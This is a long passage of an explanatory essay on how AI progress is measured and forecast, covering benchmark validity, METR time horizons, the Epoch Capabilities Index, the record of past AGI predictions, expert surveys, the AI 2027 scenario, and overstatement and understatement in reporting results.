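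More importantly for general AI, Desai and colleagues also found that a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often ranked the models as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. Perhaps the tests don't measure separate abilities, or perhaps models that improve in one ability usually improve in the other, as Krakauer's general factor would suggest. Desai and colleagues did not remove such a factor, so their results can't show which explanation is right. Either way, high scores on ten of these tests provide much less evidence than high scores on ten independent tests would.

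The format of a test also affected the rankings. In one analysis, a shared format (such as multiple choice, or free answers marked by an AI) predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. A model could therefore look good at several abilities partly because it is good at one kind of test.

Problems with construct validity are common. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in almost all of them.

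| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain | 27.0% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions in the reviewed papers were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Questions chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a school exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers. Without a measure of uncertainty, nobody can tell whether a two-point lead is luck. The review covers papers up to 2024, so it doesn't include ARC-AGI-3 or METR's time horizon.

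In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should stop testing models for intelligence and instead measure how broadly and reliably they perform. They show that models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles do not always do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. Their proposal is sensible for choosing a useful model, but the mismatch is weak evidence against ARC, because people may prefer an answer for its tone, which ARC was never meant to predict.

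### Joining one test to the next

Measuring progress over several years usually requires more than one test, because each saturates or needs repairs. Costa found tests hard to combine when he tried to forecast AI milestones. He wanted, among other things, to relate models' abilities to their training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. He assembled public records on 62 systems up to August 2026, but only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, and METR had not measured any of the 35 whose weights anyone can download.

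Costa also found that 52 of his 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so a mistake in either could affect all 52. They seem to be even less independent than that, because METR derives a system's 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve. Costa includes both horizons for 26 systems, which would account for all 52 results. If each system counted once, METR would supply 26 of 45 results, or 58%.

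The figures show how little evidence there is for one popular kind of forecast, which predicts what AI will be able to do by extending a trend in computing power. But Costa acknowledges that he selected the sample. He chose systems partly because they had the records his forecast needed, so it is not surprising that METR's results dominate, and this doesn't mean that most measurements of AI come from METR.

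METR's own test illustrates the problem of linking versions. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to a new harness. It published both old and new estimates for these seven models:

| Model | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
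| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models were the same, but the weakest ones now had shorter horizons and the strongest ones longer. Costa describes the relationship between the two versions with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

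If the slope *β* were 1, every horizon would change by the same factor, and the doubling time would stay the same. With Costa's estimated slope of 1.206, two models one doubling apart on the old version are 1.206 doublings apart on the new one, and a tenfold difference becomes 16-fold.

A steeper slope makes progress look faster. On the old version of the test, the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023. Dividing by 1.206 gives 137 days, and METR's figure for the new version is 131. The doubling time got about a month shorter because the test changed, not because AI had sped up.

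METR also fitted a trend line across both versions, using the old estimates for models before 2023 and the new ones for the rest. The doubling time over the whole period was still about 196 days, but the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. The later part of such a chart has a more stretched scale than the earlier part, so readers may see acceleration that comes only from combining the two versions.

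The slope doesn't show which version is more accurate, and its value is uncertain because only seven models were compared. The 95% interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390. METR's January figures in the table give a slope of about 1.26. Costa used data from August, so his lower figure may reflect the correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. He estimates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 models tested on both versions. Testers could prepare by keeping a set of weak, average and strong models to run on every new version.

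### When many imperfect tests agree

The best reply to these criticisms is that many imperfect tests can be good evidence when their scores rise or fall together. Leaked answers raise scores, wrong answer keys lower them, and changing the harness can do either. If scores rise rapidly on dozens of tests made by different people, the tests' faults are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

Rising scores on many tests are more convincing evidence of progress if the tests have different faults. Companies train their models for many benchmarks at once, and answers to any public test can leak, so some errors probably raise most scores together. But AI has also improved on very different tests, which is reassuring. For example, on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, the best agent's successes rose from six projects to 51. AI has also proved open mathematical problems, and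 it could not have memorised those proofs because none existed.

Researchers can use a combined index to compare models that took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea behind one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, and a later model took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how the two models compare, which helps researchers estimate how much harder the hard test is than the easy one. With enough overlaps, researchers can place all the models and tests on a single scale.

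Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a test:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* determines how sharply the test separates models near that difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. ARC-AGI-1 and a programming test called WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but *α* is 0.21 for ARC and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 72% on ARC and 59% on WeirdML. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores and estimates their uncertainty.

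The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to these two. It adjusts scores for lucky guesses and known error rates, and requires at least four results per model. It also treats the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate tests, each with its own difficulty and slope, which avoids the mistake of linking their scores as if they came from the same test.

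Ho and colleagues found that capability on this kind of scale rose steadily over time, even though their method used no information about release dates. This is good evidence of broad progress, but the same results could look like accelerating progress on a different scale. When Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, the slope was 0.976 on one common scale and 1.984 on another.

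Epoch AI accepts in its *FAQ* that developers can optimise for benchmarks, which would make some models look more capable than they are. If leaked answers raised every model's score on one test, the calculation would mostly lower that test's estimated difficulty, with little harm done. But if they raised the newest models' scores on many tests, the effect would look the same as greater capability. Companies may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces that problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

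The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a similar index under more controlled conditions. Costa reports that CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro used fixed harnesses, limited how much text models could process, included tasks CAISI had kept private, and reported the cost. Epoch AI instead takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across different settings. CAISI's approach compares models more fairly, while Epoch AI's makes it easier to include many models and old results.

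Neither approach can measure an ability that none of its tests cover. A single number also doesn't show where a model is strong and where it is weak, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field. The Epoch index has no maximum and no mark for human-level ability, so a score doesn't show how close a model is to general AI. A score of 160 would show only that a model is as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 is ahead of a model at 140.

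## What past failed predictions should teach

No test measures how far a system is from general AI, so people who want to know when it will arrive depend on forecasts. AI researchers have made these since the 1950s. The most famous early forecasts expected too much of AI, so sceptics often dismiss current ones, but forecasters have also often expected too little, especially in recent years.

### Predictions that came too early

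| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | It took 40 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do within 20 years | They were not |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | AI will start improving itself explosively around 1978 | It did not |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved within a generation | It was not |
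| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within 5 years, or perhaps 10 | Hospitals still rely on radiologists |
| Elon Musk | 2019 | Tesla will have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year | It did not |

The mathematician I. J. Good kept postponing the date by which he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, 16 years later than he had predicted eight years before.

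Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Ten years later, software reads many kinds of scan well, but hospitals still hire radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading images and was wrong about the timing. His advice assumed that software that reads scans well would soon replace radiologists, and he was more wrong about that than about the technology.

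Predictions about driverless cars failed more clearly. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls that the Guardian told readers in 2015 that they would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and that several carmakers had set the same date. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, but most people still drive their own cars.

Some early forecasts were less foolish than they sound. Muehlhauser (2016) read many of them in their original context for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research. Simon's line about "any work that a man can do", often dated 1965, comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. He expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, in rough surroundings, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact. He was wrong about what machines could do by 1980, but he didn't predict that they would replace everyone.

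Minsky may never have made the most quoted forecast, that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. A 1970 article in Life magazine attributed it to him, but he denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in other ways too. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was fit to explore the moon for months.

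Most of the field was more cautious than its famous members. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that these researchers were not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys. People who treat Simon and Minsky as typical are therefore comparing the boldest researchers of the 1960s with the whole field today.

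### How the AI winters taught caution

In 1973 James Lighthill gave the British government a very negative report on AI's prospects, and the government then cut off AI research funding to all but two universities. The American defence research agency DARPA reduced its support at about the same time. Researchers call such periods of lost confidence and funding "AI winters". Historians disagree about how severe this one was. Nils Nilsson, for example, describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years because governments and companies kept paying for practical applications.

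Those applications were mainly expert systems, programs that followed rules written by human specialists. One of them was saving a computer maker an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But expert systems often failed in situations their authors had not foreseen, and a new AI winter began in the late 1980s. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to use the term "artificial intelligence" in job applications. Machine learning researchers often insisted that they worked in a different field.

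Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 suggested that human-level AI might come soon, and that older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that it is almost certain to be right but doesn't help anyone plan.

### Predictions that came too late

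MATH tests AI on problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021, when the best AI score was 6.9%, professional forecasters competing for prize money predicted 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, which the forecasters had not expected until about 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022), whose group created MATH, admits that he had thought their forecast too optimistic. Someone had told the group that MATH was pointless because AI was nowhere near being able to solve it.

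Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were just bad at forecasting. The website they used limited how much uncertainty they could express, so he paid another group about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. This group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. Timing exaggerated the miss somewhat, since the record score came out on the day of the deadline. But AI did slightly worse than predicted on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

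A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters" with excellent general forecasting records. The table shows the chances they gave to four results that AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
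| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave the four results an average chance of under 10%, and all four happened. This suggests they underestimated AI progress, although events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. The four results are also not independent, because one unexpected improvement in language models would raise all the scores. The same tournament's forecasts for cheap green hydrogen and for capturing carbon dioxide from the air were far too optimistic, so the superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general.

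More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI, including ARC Prize's expectation that AI would need more moves than people in its games. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she considered this much too low and guessed over 100. Astra reached roughly 40 hours in September. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 85 hours by the end of December, so her January forecast was clearly too low and her March one may be a little too high.

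Cotra also gave each of five tasks an 80% chance of being done by AI in 2026, and each of five harder ones a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. She checked them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and arguably a third, making a simple interactive novel. It had arguably done one of the harder ones, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, but was far from being able to organise a wedding. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities look quite good so far.

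### What surveys of experts show

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level. As Sarma and colleagues report, experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. AI Impacts points out that the study compared failed predictions with all predictions, including the failed ones, rather than old predictions with new ones, so some similarity was inevitable. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a similar collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Still, nobody has shown that AI experts are good at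 predicting this date.

In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. She had meant the two questions to be equivalent. The 77-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion and made up an answer on the spot.

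Grace also asked about 32 specific milestones, such as writing a school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander later compared the answers with what happened. Of the milestones he could judge, the 2016 group had put six too early and six too late, as you would hope from unbiased forecasts. But when Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly different people, nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. Respondents predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Grace's judges agreed that a program had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the experts had placed four to ten years away.

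Alexander suggests that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of a date. Someone who thinks a problem is hard but solvable might say "six years" in 2016 and "six years" again in 2022. If AI solves it in 2023, the first answer looks much better than the second, though both took the same amount of thought. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone forecast moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept the same dates, and would have moved six years if they had kept the same number of years, so their behavior seems to be about halfway between the two.

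Since then the dates have moved earlier. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, and the median for full automation of labour went from 2164 to 2116. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the definition used there is fairly easy to meet. Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction probably started too far the other way. But forecasters also read each other, so some of the movement may be imitation.

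Survey forecasts also depend on who answers. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that people who agree to answer a survey about AGI almost certainly already think AGI is worth discussing. This would tend to make the predicted dates too early, though it can't explain why the 2022 respondents expected AI to take longer than it did to reach the essay and poker milestones.

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) suggests much more doubt. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that more than three-quarters of its respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The results of 2026 don't settle whether they were right, because companies did more than make their models bigger. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggests that researchers who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to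 join AI companies. If so, a survey of academics would find more doubt than there is in the field as a whole.

### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at the leading company and then reaches superintelligence, all within 2027. Its many numerical predictions make it unusually easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At that pace, something the scenario expected to take six months takes eight.

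The scenario was most accurate on revenue, predicting an annualised $18 billion for OpenAI when the actual figure was about $20 billion. It was least accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it expected the top score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The test contains some faulty problems, but they can't explain a score that low.

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66% in February. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. By all of these measures, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was much closer than the forecasts for MATH.

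Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since moved his dates in both directions. By late 2025 he had gone from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main reason was that METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had thought. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but admitted that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough.

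In the newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

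The biggest reason for the latest revision was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the forecasters calculate that AI is speeding up progress there 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. The model may have been wrong, as they believe, but METR's estimate, which depended heavily on which companies' AI models it included, could also be too high. Revising a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but a date that moves from 2027 to 2030 and back in about a year and a half is too unstable to plan around, especially when the latest move depends so much on one uncertain measurement.

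### Does "they were wrong before" lower the odds now?

Forecasters can predict how something will turn out by looking at how similar things, called its reference class, have turned out. Confident predictions that general AI is near seem to form such a class, and their record is terrible. Mitchell also suggests that the same mistake recurs because people see a machine do something impressive and assume that the field is that much closer to general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

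Past failed predictions don't show how far away general AI is. Until an event happens, every prediction whose date has passed is wrong, so we would see only failures whether general AI was one year away or a hundred. The day before the first aeroplane flew, for example, everyone who had predicted an earlier date had been wrong.

How long people have waited does tell us something. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. If it has failed to happen in *n* trials, the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* is

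$$P = \frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

If each year since 1956, when the field began, counts as a failed trial, then *n* = 70 and Laplace's rule of succession gives a 12% chance of general AI in the next ten years. The rule doesn't determine which year to start from, and someone could just as reasonably start in 2010, around when deep learning took off. Then *n* = 16 and the chance is 37%.

The rule also uses only the count of past failures. No AI had won gold at any of the 63 Mathematical Olympiads held by 2022, so the rule gives a 4.5% chance of a win in at least one of the next three. This is between the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6%, and AI won gold at the third. Public results in 2022 already showed that the best score on the MATH benchmark had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in a year, which was much better evidence than the count.

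Past failures are a good reason to give little weight to an expert's confidence that general AI will arrive soon. But they are not evidence that it is far off, and they don't weaken independent evidence that it is close.

Those who take current forecasts seriously argue that forecasters now have years of scores to extrapolate, whereas researchers in the 1960s had a few striking demonstrations. The scores do seem to help. After the poor forecasts of 2022, Steinhardt made forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH and MMLU results both fell near the middle of his ranges. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

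The forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were much better than Simon's. The 421 people surveyed predicted scores a year ahead. Their median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were a little too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% predicted, 80.9% actual) and much too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills (62% predicted, 82% actual).

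Better measurement would have fixed only part of what went wrong in the 1950s. Simon was wrong about when a computer would win at chess, and tracking chess programs' results might have corrected his forecast. But many of his colleagues also believed that a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, and they couldn't have discovered that mistake from chess data. Today's forecasters can likewise predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about what a high score means.

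The 2025 survey supports this worry. The same people who predicted benchmark scores well expected leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the scores no better or worse than those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relation between people's short-term accuracy and their beliefs about the dangers of this century. Good short-term forecasts are therefore little help in choosing between people who disagree about the long term.

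Forecasts based on measured inputs can also mislead. In 2020 Cotra estimated when companies could afford enough computing power to match the human brain, and got a median date for AGI of around 2050. Later updates to models of this kind give dates around 2030, partly because algorithms had been improving faster than she assumed. On Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, one commenter suspected that social pressure had also pushed her toward a respectable-sounding date. Alexander replied that she had used the only study of algorithmic progress available at the time. His explanation seems more likely, but either way one poor estimate moved the result by many years.

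Correct predictions can also count in a forecaster's favor. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls people who staked their careers on AI a decade ago, when he thought this was a bad bet, and who turned out to be right. That is a good reason to listen to them, but he names people who became prominent because they were right, and we hear less about those who bet on AI in 1965 or 1985. They were also right that AI would matter enormously, which is different from being right about when it will be generally intelligent.

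Past failures justify wide ranges and little trust in any particular year, but not adding a decade to every forecast. On tasks that people can measure, many of the worst recent errors came from underestimating progress. An argument for a long delay has to be based on what AI still can't do, such as work reliably where nobody can check the answer.

Whether a past prediction failed depends on what one means by general AI. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, and Mitchell quoted this in 2021 as an example of the field's optimism. By Chen and colleagues' standard, he was right almost to the year, but by the stricter standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 was still well short in 2025. The organisers of the 2022 tournament avoided this problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.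 Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The outcome will show which group better predicted Bostrom's judgment, but people who reject his definition could still say that AGI has not arrived.

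## Overstatement, understatement and the interests of the speaker

Most people learn about AI's progress from descriptions, which can overstate or understate the evidence. AI researchers were complaining about this long before companies began selling chatbots.

### Naming a program after an ability

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott ridiculed colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that such a researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested that the researcher instead call the main loop "G0034" and see if he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

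Suppose a program reads "Anna gave Ben the book" and stores the third word under the name RECEIVER. When asked who has the book, it prints the stored word. The name RECEIVER suggests that the program knows what giving is. If the programmer changes the name to G0034, the program works exactly as before, but readers can easily see that it only copies the third word.

McDermott admitted that he made such mistakes himself. Ireson-Paine describes another, in which a researcher lists the shortcomings of one version of a program and then acts as though this were the same as having written the next version.

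Suggestive names are still common. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, point out that "reading comprehension" once referred to a grand challenge for AI but came to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. Other researchers examined one such dataset, made from news stories, and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions. Only 2% required more than one sentence, and the rest were ambiguous or faulty. A system could therefore get a high score for reading comprehension without connecting one sentence to the next.

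However, McDermott's renaming test doesn't always make a system look less capable. If we renamed the "reasoning" of a 2026 model G0034, its mathematical proofs would still be correct.

Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise researchers who present speculation as explanation. Their main example is batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. The 2015 paper that introduced it attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the way signals inside the network change as it learns. The paper never defined how to measure this change, and later work suggests that the explanation may be wrong. By then another paper had called the problem "well-known". The technique's success made the explanation look better supported than it was.

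Claims about general AI often combine a result with an explanation for it. If someone says that a model solved a set of puzzles because it reasons as people do, the score is evidence only that it solved the puzzles. Testing the explanation requires a separate experiment, such as the one in which Mitchell's group asked models for the rule behind each answer.

Lipton and Steinhardt include examples from their own papers and call their account of the causes speculative. They suspect that the press and investors reward exaggeration. Lipton had worked with investors and found that media coverage of a startup's research sometimes attracted them.

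### Ten problems that were already solved

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved problems left by Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew from a fairly modest post. After that post, the mathematician Mark Sellke said that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that these had been open for decades.

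Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers. Sellke's phrase was accurate, but Weil's version was false, and Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation".

The correction took about a weekend. By the morning of Monday, 20 October, the post was gone and OpenAI staff who had spread it had apologised, according to *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025). Demis Hassabis, head of the rival company Google DeepMind, had called the episode "embarrassing". The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked about OpenAI falling for its own hype.

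Some of the criticism went too far the other way. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and presented them as its own. By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references, and Weil had presented the solutions as new. Bloom, who keeps the list of problems, thought the model's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough". It had found papers that he had missed. Olson also thought OpenAI's path to superintelligence was looking "ever fuzzier". Seven months later, one of the company's models did solve a famous Erdős problem.

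Weil did not become much less ambitious. In January 2026 he told an interviewer that he expected more humility that year, but in February he spoke of fitting the next 25 years of science into five. By then he had better evidence. *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Weil cited several Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 had helped to solve and whose solutions Terence Tao had verified.

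OpenAI changed its procedure more than its tone when it announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time, outside mathematicians checked the proof before the announcement. Sellke was one of two people who had verified it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). OpenAI published the proof, an abridged record of the model's reasoning, and a companion paper by mathematicians, including Bloom. It also measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power. Marcus asked for this kind of information in October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results at once.

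OpenAI still controlled the presentation. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the company had solicited the companion paper. Several of the experts it consulted said that a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically much richer than a counterexample. The main text of the announcement quotes their praise but omits this reservation. This is ordinary publicity, and much less serious than announcing solutions that had already been published.

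### How caveats disappear

Weil's post was wrong partly because it left out the words "listed as". Measurements of AI progress lose their qualifications in a similar way. Thomas Kwa of METR told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that hype strips out the caveats. The magazine's article called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR recommended the article as "particularly nuanced", so at least some of the press keeps the caveats.

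METR's 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is easy to shorten to "AI can do 12 hours of work", which omits the failures, the type of task and the uncertainty. The headline of Faisal's article about GPT-6 Astra, "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", omits the same three things.

People with opposite views have used the chart as evidence. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who think it shows that general AI is close, and people worried about safety who think it shows that disaster is close. The chart measures neither the number of jobs AI can replace nor the risk that AI takes over. Marcus, who thought little of the chart, wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's paper did not claim its findings applied to tasks in general, but that posts on social media did.

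Careful wording does not always prevent this. Lipton and Steinhardt recall a paper that limited its claim of human-level performance to one image-classification test, ImageNet. Popular articles still described image classifiers as "surpassing human abilities".

Missing caveats can also make AI look worse. For example, the claim "AI slows programmers down by 19%" leaves out that METR's first trial used early-2025 tools in a setting that was hard for AI.

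### When old failures pass for current ones

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned that researchers trying to avoid hype often make AI seem less capable than it is. He was then at New York University and studied natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. One of his examples is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who added misleading text to passages in a reading test. People still answered correctly, but the best systems did much worse. Bowman compared the study's best system with two later ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

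| System | Year | Original test | With misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

In two years, systems went from 61 points below a perfect score on the harder version of the test to 31 points below. Papers published after that still cited Jia and Liang as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Someone who read only the analyses would have thought that language models could not do the task.

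Other mistakes come from forgetting how a test was built. Some researchers build tests entirely from questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero, however good it is, and similar models also do badly. Such a test can help find weaknesses, but the low score doesn't measure how common those weaknesses are.

Bowman's most philosophical example is a 2020 paper in which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman finds the argument convincing under that definition, but it doesn't predict how well the system will translate a letter or answer a question about the letter. Later papers cited the argument as though it did.

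Researchers may be tempted to stress a system's weaknesses to stop people from using it harmfully. Bowman thinks this can backfire. Suppose an employer uses AI to sort job applications and finds it works well for him. If researchers have told him that the system understands nothing, he has little reason to believe them when they add, correctly, that it discriminates against some applicants. Understating what AI can do also leaves people less time to prepare for what comes next. Forecasts of AI performance on the MATH benchmark, made the same year as Bowman's paper, were far too low.

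His remedy is for anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He asks this only about failures because researchers usually repeat a success with the next generation of models but rarely check whether an old failure persists.

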